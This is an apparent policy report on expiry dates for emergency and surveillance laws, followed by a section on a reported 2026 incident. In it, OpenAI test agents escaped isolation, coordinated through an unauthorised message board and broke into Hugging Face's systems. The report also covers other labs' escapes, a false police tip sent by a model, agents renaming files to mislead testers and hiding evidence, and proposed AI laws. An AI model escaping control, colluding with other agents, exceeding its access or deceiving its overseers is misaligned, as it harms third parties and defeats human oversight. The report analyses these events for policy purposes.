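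The deadline did give individual senators leverage. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, blocked the 45-day extension until the intelligence committee's leaders asked the government to publish a secret court opinion, according to CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026). The opinion described problems the court had found with the filtering tools. The leaders asked for publication within 15 days, but the opinion was still secret in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The court's yearly approval, which attracts far less attention than the votes in Congress, had done more to expose the problem than any of those votes.

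The lapse has so far stopped very little. The law keeps existing court orders in force until they run out, which the Brennan Center calculates will be in March 2027. A court upheld a similar clause in 2008, when Yahoo refused to cooperate during an earlier gap. Once the current orders run out, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. In November the intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore the law, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to restore it through the annual defence bill, before a new Congress more inclined to reform it took office.

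### The chemical plants

A deadline can also remove a programme that almost everyone wants to keep. In 2006 Congress gave DHS three years' authority to set security standards for plants holding chemicals that terrorists might steal or blow up, and repeatedly extended that authority. The early deadlines were useful. In 2011 an internal memo revealed that DHS had not approved any plant's security plan after four years of work, and in 2014 Congress rewrote the programme's rules as part of a four-year renewal.

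In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards for two years. The chemical industry supported the extension, partly because companies had already paid to comply. With two days left, the Senate could pass the bill in time only if nobody objected. Senator Rand Paul objected because he wanted Congress to pass his own bill on duplicate programmes. The authority for the standards expired, and Congress had still not restored it two years later.

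The programme had covered about 3,200 plants. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that ran it, said it had been carrying out about 160 inspections and checking about 9,000 names against the terrorist watchlist each month. Both stopped immediately because the law had no clause like the one that kept Section 702 running.

Paul's objection had some basis, because GAO had pointed out in 2018 that DHS did not measure how much less vulnerable the programme had made the plants. But the lapse ended the programme without establishing whether it worked.

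### Six-monthly votes on the Coronavirus Act

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 ran to more than 300 pages and went through Parliament in six days. Most of its temporary powers were set to expire after two years, though ministers could end them sooner or extend them by six months at a time. Under pressure from MPs, the government added a House of Commons vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers. If the Commons voted no, ministers would have to end them within 21 days.

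MPs renewed the powers each time, by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 after a 90-minute debate, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal count in October 2021. They had to keep or reject the temporary provisions as a whole, so an MP who objected to the detention powers could vote against them only by also voting against, for instance, video hearings in the courts.

The votes had some effect. Before the first one, backbenchers threatened to rebel, and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised that, wherever possible, the Commons would vote on major national restrictions before they took effect. MPs voted on the November lockdown the day before it began. Ministers also dropped a dozen provisions around the time of the March 2021 review, probably in part because they had to defend the list.

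The review was much worse at catching abuse. One power let police detain people who might be infectious. The Crown Prosecution Service checked the more than 200 charges brought under it in the first year and found every one unlawful. MPs renewed the power anyway in March 2021, and ministers gave it up only late that year. Most of the remaining provisions expired on schedule in March 2022. Ministers extended a few, mainly on court hearings, while Parliament wrote permanent rules on video links.

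The Coronavirus Act is the clearest success for a fixed end date among these cases, but also the easiest. Its powers were tied to one disease, vaccines had made that disease less deadly, and the lockdowns never depended on the Act. Ministers in England imposed them under a 1984 public health law that had no expiry date.

### Temporary laws in other countries

In 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings, which killed 21 people. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for a quarter of a century, then replaced it with a permanent law.

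Canada's sunset clause worked better for a while, but such clauses cannot stop a legislature from restoring powers after the next crisis. After September 2001, Canada let judges compel witnesses to testify about terrorism and let police make preventive arrests, both for five years. Police had never made such an arrest when the powers came up for renewal in 2007, and the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them. Parliament restored both in April 2013, nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing, an attack in another country that neither power would have prevented.

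Legal scholars who have studied these clauses are mostly lukewarm about them. John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) found that their record was mixed. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams were doubtful about Australia's in a 2012 article. In 2006, for example, the Australian Parliament gave ten more years to the domestic intelligence agency's power to question and detain people, which it had first passed for three. This research consists of case histories, and nobody can compare the same law with and without an expiry date. It gives reason to doubt that an expiry date forces a careful review, but it cannot show how many powers governments never sought because they would have had to defend them again.

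### Making each renewal harder

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a stronger version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a major attack, the executive could use emergency powers for a week or two without legislative approval. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for about two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. He argued that a real and continuing danger should win that much support, and that as the danger faded, a minority could end the powers by blocking their renewal.

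House votes on the Patriot Act give a rough idea of how Ackerman's rule would work. The House passed the act with 84 per cent of the vote in 2001, but only 59 per cent voted for the first version of its renewal in December 2005, and 62 per cent for an extension in 2011. The 2005 renewal would have narrowly failed at the rule's 60 per cent stage. This is only an illustration, because Ackerman designed the rule for short emergencies, not surveillance statutes, and members would vote differently if the threshold were higher.

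The Senate provides better evidence, since it usually needs 60 votes out of 100 to end a debate. In December 2005 the same renewal won only 52. Its supporters then added safeguards for civil liberties in a second bill, and the Senate passed the renewal by 89 votes to 10. The high threshold made them bargain, as Ackerman hoped it would. The chemical programme came before the Senate with only a day or two left, when any one senator could block renewal, and one did. An escalating rule lets a small minority end a bad measure, but it also lets that minority demand concessions for renewing a good one.

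A government may also avoid the rule altogether by finding another legal basis for the same power, and it gains more by doing so when the renewal rule is stricter. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the rule, which Ackerman cited. Parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but any further extension needs 60 per cent. During COVID-19, the government instead declared a national state of disaster under an ordinary statute that lets a minister extend it month by month, and it lasted more than two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a similar suggestion in a June 2026 letter from two US Senate committee chairmen, who urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to replace Section 702.

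### What a useful deadline needs

Someone independent has to see the evidence before legislators vote on renewal. The telephone programme ended because a leak revealed it to the public, a board with access to classified information could report what it had achieved, and a deadline then made Congress act. No deadline before 2013 had that effect. But a board is a weak safeguard if a president can remove its members, and a report that arrives three weeks before expiry is nearly useless. Legislators could make the report due six months before expiry and require the agency to collect the necessary data from the first day.

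Expiry dates should also fall at different times. Congress faced sixteen sections expiring on one day in 2005, and British MPs had a single vote on dozens of powers. Separate dates would have let legislators renew the useful powers and drop the rest, but each date takes up legislative time and gives opponents and opportunists another chance to delay renewal. Staggered dates therefore make most sense for a few intrusive or expensive powers.

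Whether a programme expires or continues when a legislature deadlocks should depend on the harm a mistaken lapse would do. Suppose a programme costs $75 million a year, about what the chemical one did, and would prevent losses of $300 million a year if it works. Continuing it is the better choice if it has more than a one in four chance of working. A power to collect everyone's telephone records also reduces privacy, so it needs a higher chance of success to justify it, and expiry is a sensible default. For a cheap safeguard like the chemical inspections, Congress could instead have extended the programme for a year on a shrinking budget. That would have kept up the pressure for a decision without stopping the watchlist checks overnight.

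## Has the first major AI incident happened, and what was done about it?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack vulnerable software. The test was meant to run in an isolated environment, but the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which developers use to share AI models and data. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, members of Congress introduced two bills on the most powerful AI systems.

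### What the models did and did not harm

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack and had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

The models in effect broke into a company to get data that would help them cheat on the test. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports more than 17,000 recorded actions over one weekend. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, later found that about 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly working alone, had cooperated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

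The agents took data from Hugging Face's internal systems. The company said it had found no evidence that they had altered the public models, datasets or applications on its site. A tampered model could have spread to everyone who downloaded it. SecureWorld notes that the company's statement rested on its own investigation. Booth judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and thought similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

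Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, the same day METR published its findings. Five weeks is very quick compared with homeland security, where the first serious evaluations often took most of a decade. Jackson and Ford still found the limits of the outside investigation more alarming than its findings.

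Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reported four between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026). This brings the total to at least seven incidents at four developers.

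In October Anthropic disclosed a further set of unintended actions on real websites. In one, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times (October 2026).

The series of disclosures does not show that such incidents were becoming more common. Companies probably looked harder for them after July, and may have found it easier to admit to them once OpenAI had done so.

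### A warning shot or a security lapse?

Muncaster (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine that OpenAI described the breach as a "warning shot" to the world. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a turning point and the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. She added that AI developers had long expected something like it. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the event was new, and that the interesting question is why this one caught people's attention.

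*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that industry critics instead blame many of these events on poor security at the companies that build the technology. The evidence for this is good. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice an attack that went on for days. Jackson and Ford report that the company had missed several chances to spot the activity, the earliest in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. Anthropic's models got out because of a setup mistake.

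Lapses explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but they do not fully explain why the agents then attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Part of the reason is that the test, according to OpenAI, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so the agents were doing what the test rewarded.

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the breach mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not want) to solve hard tasks. Its August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also points to difficult tasks "without a safe exit", which presumably means that the agents had no approved way to give up.

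There is some reason to distrust the phrase "warning shot" when a developer uses it. It makes the model sound formidable and the danger sound like everyone's problem, whereas "lapse" suggests negligence. Axios noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington a week after the disclosure to press for the quick release of the model that had just hacked Hugging Face. But a company protecting its reputation would be unlikely to say that its models were misaligned, so the later explanation that they were deserves more weight.

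The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, better isolation and monitoring should come first. If poor security was the whole problem, incidents should then become rare at companies that have fixed it. If agents under pressure tend to look for any way past an obstacle, incidents will continue even at those companies, and developers will also have to change how they train the models. Regulators could find out which is right only if companies also report harmless incidents.

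### The damage was small, but the news was not

The breach's damage alone was too small to justify expensive protection against an exact repeat. Suppose its total cost to everyone involved was $10 million. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the number of such breaches would break even only if 20 of them would otherwise happen every year.

The case for acting rests on what the breach showed about the risk of worse events. If AI agents might one day do $10 billion of damage, the same safeguard would break even at one such event every 50 years. The breach showed that agents can complete an attack on a real company, that they may do so without instructions, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for days. Each of these findings makes a $10 billion event more likely than it seemed in June, though nobody can say by how much.

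None of the seven incidents is known to have killed anyone or done great damage, but that is weak reassurance. Even if one in three escapes led to disaster, independently of the others, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of the seven did. The true proportion is very likely far lower, but seven cases are too few to establish that.

The breach fits Birkland's conditions for a focusing event better than the pandemic did. It was sudden, it happened to an identifiable company, and the public and most officials learned about it at the same time. Later disclosures suggest that it was less rare than it looked. It is reasonable to call it the first major AI incident because of what it revealed, but not because of the damage it did.

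### The official response

Both House bills date from 23 July, but neither began as a response to the breach. The Kill Switch Act's text has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The FRONTIER Act's text is dated 22 July, but the bill grew out of a broader draft published in June. Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts this pattern. At the launch of the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin cited the breakout from OpenAI's test environment as the kind of incident that should not "stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

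State officials opened investigations and issued subpoenas, which needed no new law. A notification also went to the European Union.

The Senate had several proposals by September but no agreement. John Kennedy, a Republican, was about to introduce his own kill switch bill, and Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican, had a safety bill and had also worked with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on a bill to make AI companies liable for harm. Senators said none of the proposals would advance, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the same day that President Trump still opposed regulation.

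Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, after meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027.

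Also in October, three federal bodies published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. California followed with recommendations in November.

As of early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the breach has not led to any federal law. By comparison, Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Representative Ted Lieu, who wrote the Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before then. If it fails, it has a good chance of a hearing in the new Congress, because in January Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party will control.

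### The Kill Switch Act would probably have missed the breach

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let DHS order them to do so after a "covered incident". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies the July breach as the event behind the bill, but points to two limits in the bill's text that seem to exclude the breach.

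One limit is that the bill covers a company only if it offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The main model behind the July incident was an internal research model with no customers and no revenue. Read literally, the revenue test would also exclude every model in its first calendar year on sale, often the newest and most capable ones. DHS could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

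A covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The breach began during a test, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. DHS could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

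Without that exemption, the breach would count as an incident. One kind of covered incident requires at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend, also counts and has no minimum damage.

The bill also targets the wrong weakness, at least for the July incident. A company can switch off a system only after it notices a problem. OpenAI did not notice for days, and nothing made public suggests it lacked the means to stop its own models. The reporting deadline would not have helped much either. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face did.

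An order under the emergency power would have no set end date, and the law itself does not expire. A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

Broadband Breakfast reported on 30 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

### The FRONTIER Act comes closer

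The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. "Loss of control" of a model counts, with no minimum damage and no exemption for tests. The report must say whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, so the bill is clearly meant to cover unreleased models.

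The bill would therefore probably have covered the breach, if the model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That threshold could cause trouble later, because improvements in efficiency let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The bill requires officials to consider these improvements when they review the threshold. The improvements are a reason to lower it, but the bill only allows officials to raise it.

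The 72-hour clock would not have started until OpenAI learned what its models had done. Only the message board that staff saw in late May could have prompted an earlier warning, and it is unclear whether that already counted as a "loss of control" because the bill does not define the term. The bill also does not require reports of near misses. However, large developers would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The largest would also need outside assessors, whose reviews would have to cover internal use. These provisions address the July failure better than a kill switch would, since they give someone outside the company a reason to ask how well it monitors its own tests.

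The Commerce Department could suspend a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach was far below that threshold. A first order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new written finding. Unlike the yearly renewals of the 2001 emergency, each renewal would need current evidence, and a court could review it.

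Congress would need to amend the bills before passing both. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for the government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to it, so if both became law, a company could argue that DHS's shutdown power was unenforceable in cases of imminent catastrophic risk.

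Neither bill requires an evaluation of whether it makes incidents less frequent. The FRONTIER Act calls for a yearly GAO report on the market for outside assessors. It also requires a yearly summary of reported incidents for Congress and the president, starting by January 2028. That summary would be a useful start for an evaluation, but without near misses it would cover only part of the problem.

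As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. On 19 November its co-sponsor Lori Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but Broadband Breakfast found that no revised text had followed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Laws already in force

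California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. State officials said that the breach fell below the threshold. This is because the law covers loss of control of a model only when it is "causing death or bodily injury". The FRONTIER Act lists the same kind of incident without that condition. Without it, the state can learn about a dangerous failure before it hurts someone, rather than only afterwards.

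The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines mostly by harm, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The breach would be hard to fit into that list, so the notification is not evidence that the law required one.

In liability cases, courts usually ask whether someone suffered a loss and who caused it, regardless of whether the model was on sale or under test, so Hawley and Murphy's approach would avoid many of the gaps in the other bills. But a liability rule is weakest in a case like this one. Hugging Face could claim only what it had lost, which was probably little compared with what OpenAI spends on testing, and the damages would not reflect the possibility of something far worse.

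### A definition that fits

The October guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and "may or may not affect an external party". The July breach clearly qualifies, and the unauthorised message board would too if the agencies regarded it as significant. The guidance also covers near misses, events that could foreseeably have become control incidents but did not.

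The definition leaves out cases in which an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because the agent is then following the attacker's instructions. It also separates control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. An agent that made payments or moved machinery without permission would cause a control incident even if it hacked nothing. In July OpenAI had a control incident, and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident as a result.

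Several of the ten practices for companies address what went wrong in the summer, including restricting communication between agents, assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a set-up, and checking that monitoring works. Another is to give outsiders a way to report that a company's agents have attacked them. Hugging Face, which reported an attack by an unknown party to the police, could have used such a channel. The practices are cheap and easy to revise, but voluntary. The agencies have left a common severity scale for future work, so for now the same term covers a trivial rule breach and an attack by 700 agents.

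| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it have covered the July breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal key practices | Published in October, voluntary | Yes, including the earlier warning signs if significant |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand for reports | Window runs to mid-February 2027 | Probably, but Congress has passed no law to back it |
| Kill Switch Act | In committee | Probably not |
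| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Reporting probably yes, emergency orders no |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | Not law | Only the losses that a victim could prove |
| California's reporting law | In force | No, according to state officials |
| EU AI Act | In force | Doubtful, though a notification took place |

The measure with the best definition is not legally binding, while the laws companies must obey were written for incidents that have already hurt someone.

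### When AI was not the cause

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. After a summer of news about escaped AI agents, many people suspected AI. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, the Associated Press reported in November 2026.

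Suspicion was reasonable that week, but legislation based on it would have repeated the mistake made after the crash of TWA flight 800, when the government bought precautions against a bomb that never existed. None of the reporting rules would have helped settle the question, because they require developers to report what their models did, and no model had done anything. Officials needed a quick way to find the cause of each failure and announce it publicly.

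AI may still have played an indirect part. AI systems have been finding flaws in software, organisations are hurrying to patch them, and a rushed patch can break the system it is meant to protect. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. Such outages are a harmful side effect of protection, like the road deaths that followed baggage screening, and any estimate of what a faster patching rule would achieve should count them.

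## How far do these lessons apply to AI?

Mueller and Stewart's case against homeland security spending depends on the premise, stated in the summary of their 2011 book, that the risk from terrorism is "quite limited". If the risk from AI is limited too, their whole argument applies to rules on AI. If it is large or growing fast, their advice on how much to spend fails, but other parts of their argument may still apply.

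### Decades of data against months

Mueller and Stewart used a database of attacks from 1970 to 2015 to estimate how many people terrorists kill, whereas the public record of AI agents breaking into outside companies on their own begins only in July 2026.

By a common statistical rule, if a kind of disaster has not happened in a given number of years, its yearly rate could be as high as three divided by that number, at 95 per cent confidence. Forty-five years without one would rule out a rate above one every 15 years. The five months since July rule out only rates above about seven a year. Counting two years of AI agents at work would lower the limit to 1.5 a year, which is still high. The rule also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for AI.

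Even a long record of terrorist attacks leaves the likelihood of the worst ones uncertain. According to *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), big attacks are so rare that estimates of their probability fluctuate most where accuracy matters most, and a poorly chosen model can severely underestimate that probability. Attacks also come in bursts rather than at a steady rate, according to START, a consortium that studies terrorism.

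Pandemics differ from AI incidents mainly in speed. No public evidence suggests that the July breach spread from company to company like an infection, so officials had months to respond.

AI is easier to study than terrorism in one respect. TSA could not test its officers on real terrorists, but a developer can run the same agent thousands of times, with and without a safeguard. The results may be misleading if agents behave differently when people are watching. Toner cites cases in which agents renamed files to mislead testers or hid evidence of what they had done. Even so, developers could learn more from a month of such tests than TSA learned about air marshals in 15 years.

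### Aberration or harbinger?

After a shock, officials have to judge whether it was a one-off or the first of a series. Mueller and Stewart argue that a very unusual event is more likely to be a one-off, but that people tend to treat it as a sign of more to come. The second wave that officials expected after the September 2001 attacks never came, and almost no terrorist attack before or since has done even a tenth as much damage. Yet about 40 per cent of Americans worried at the end of 2001 that they or a relative would become a victim, and that share had hardly changed more than a decade later.

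The July breach already looks less like an isolated event, because three other developers disclosed similar incidents within two months. Incidents could become more common without becoming more severe. The main reason to expect more severe ones is that the models are improving quickly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the longest hacking tasks that the best AI models can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released later, did significantly better than the faster trend predicted.

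The institute's hardest test is a simulated company network that its designers tried to make secure, with no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July breach, never got through it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that Britain's cyber security agency told organisations to reassess their defences. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore measures what the models can do, which is only part of the risk.

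According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the economist Tyler Cowen was among those who took comfort from how little harm the first incident did. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that a first case shows that a danger is real but not how bad it will get. A mild cough, for example, can be the first symptom of cancer.

Cowen's examples are persuasive because doctors and forecasters have seen many cancers and storms and know how they develop, but nobody has watched a series of AI incidents develop. His inference is reasonable for the models of 2026, since seven incidents without a disaster are some evidence about the eighth, but they are much weaker evidence about the models of 2028.

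### A safeguard that fails today and passes in two years

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and would halve the chance of an AI disaster that would cost $10 billion. It breaks even at a yearly risk of 4 per cent. If the risk today is 1 per cent, the safeguard saves an average of $50 million a year, a quarter of its cost, so a strict analyst would reject it. The table shows what happens if the risk doubles every year.

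| Year | Yearly risk if it doubles | Average saving | Average saving if the risk stays at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | $50 million | $50 million |
| 2 | 2 per cent | $100 million | $50 million |
| 3 | 4 per cent | $200 million | $50 million |
| 4 | 8 per cent | $400 million | $50 million |
| 5 | 16 per cent | $800 million | $50 million |

If the risk doubles every year, a safeguard that costs $1 billion over five years saves $1.55 billion, but if the risk stays constant, it saves only $250 million. In the doubling case, annual savings match the annual cost two years from now.

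The doubling is an assumption, because nobody has measured how fast the risk of an AI disaster is changing. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, but it describes its trend as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Risk could rise more slowly than models' abilities, because companies may isolate their agents better and defenders can use the same models. It could also jump once models pass some threshold. The risk cannot double for long, since one that starts at 1 per cent would pass 100 per cent within seven years.

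Officials who wanted more money after 2001 also said that the threat was growing. They had to guess what al-Qaeda could do, whereas researchers can measure what AI models can do. Claims that AI risk is rising are therefore easier to check, but any particular estimate of how fast it is rising could still be wrong.

### Losses with no clear upper limit

The table uses a fixed loss of $10 billion, but nobody knows how large the worst AI disaster could be. The economist Martin Weitzman studied the same problem in climate policy.

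*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two probability curves for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both give a 50 per cent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of 10°C or more is below one in a million on the first, a normal curve, but 1.4 per cent on the second, a Pareto curve. The Pareto curve has what economists call a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. Past data mostly concern the middle of the range, where the two curves nearly agree, so they are little help in choosing between them.

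The choice matters just as much for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that incidents costing $100 million happen once a year. If each tenfold increase in damage makes an incident 20 times rarer, $1 billion incidents cost an average of $50 million a year and $10 billion incidents cost $25 million. The total for all sizes never exceeds $200 million a year, however bad the worst case. But if each tenfold increase makes an incident only five times rarer, $1 billion incidents cost an average of $200 million a year, $10 billion incidents cost $400 million, and the average doubles with each further tenfold increase. The total then depends on the largest incident the analyst includes.

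Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is a formal and more general version of this. Nobody knows the true curve, and averaging over all the curves it might be makes the tail fatter. Past data cannot make it much thinner, because extreme events are too rare. If people also care more than proportionately about very large losses, the amount worth paying to avoid a catastrophe has no limit in his model. Weitzman did not take the unlimited amount literally, but he thought it showed that the result of a cost-benefit study could depend on an arbitrary choice of where to cut off the tail.

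He still thought that uncertainty favoured caution. Few houses burn down, but a homeowner whose two advisers disagree about fire insurance should lean towards buying it, because losing an uninsured house is much worse than paying for a policy that is never used.

Weitzman believed that the theorem mattered only for the few risks whose potential losses have no practical limit. His candidates included pandemics, asteroids and "runaway rogue computers", though he found climate change especially worrying. For AI, the main disagreement is therefore about the worst case. Break-even analysis works in the ordinary way if the worst case is a very expensive hack, but not if AI could ruin a whole society. The July breach does not settle which view is right.

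Mueller and Stewart wrote *The Curse of the Black Swan* in reply to Taleb, but some of their argument applies here. They point to shocks that changed little and argue that the biggest improvements in human life came gradually. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, for example, but patients benefited only after others had spent years working out how to mass-produce it.

These are good arguments against treating every shock as the start of a catastrophe, but they do not refute Weitzman, whose concern is with losses that nobody has seen yet. Mueller and Stewart's stronger point is that the reaction to a shock can itself be the disaster. Weitzman partly agrees, since he wanted analysts to compare a proposed remedy's worst outcomes with those of the problem it is meant to solve.

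Sunstein has looked for a rule that officials can use when they cannot estimate probabilities at all. Under maximin, the best-known candidate, officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020) he calls this "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. In *Averting Catastrophe* he argues that it may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous.

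*‘We simply do not know’* discusses AI directly and concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and the precaution doesn't sacrifice too much. When officials know at least the range of possible benefits, break-even analysis may be enough. A rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worthwhile whatever the odds within that range.

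By these standards, isolating test agents properly is an easy choice, since it costs little and the worst case without it is much worse. Whether to halt the development of more capable models is a harder question, because a halt would also give up what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He cautions that writers once used maximin to argue against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now look out of date. He also warns that a society that spent heavily on every conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left for very likely dangers.

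### When waiting pays

Officials who cannot estimate a risk may do better to wait until they can. In the earlier example of the $200 million safeguard, they might think it equally likely that the risk will double each year or stay at 1 per cent. If they buy the safeguard now and keep it for five years, they lose $100 million on average. If they wait two years, find out which is true, and buy it only if the risk is doubling, they gain $400 million on average.

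This assumes that two years are enough to find out. Watching for disasters would not answer the question in that time, because even if the risk is doubling, there is a 97 per cent chance that none will happen in the first two years. Officials would have to learn from smaller incidents, near misses and tests. If nobody collects that evidence, as nobody did for most of the measures adopted after 2001, waiting will not help them decide.

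Waiting is also a poor choice when the harm cannot be undone. Weitzman contrasts pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which soon leave the air, with carbon dioxide. By one estimate he cites, about 70 per cent of the peak level of extra carbon dioxide would remain a century after emissions stopped, and about 40 per cent after a thousand years.

AI models can be of either type. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved in the July breach. Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Even a letter defending open models, organised by the chip maker Nvidia, says that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

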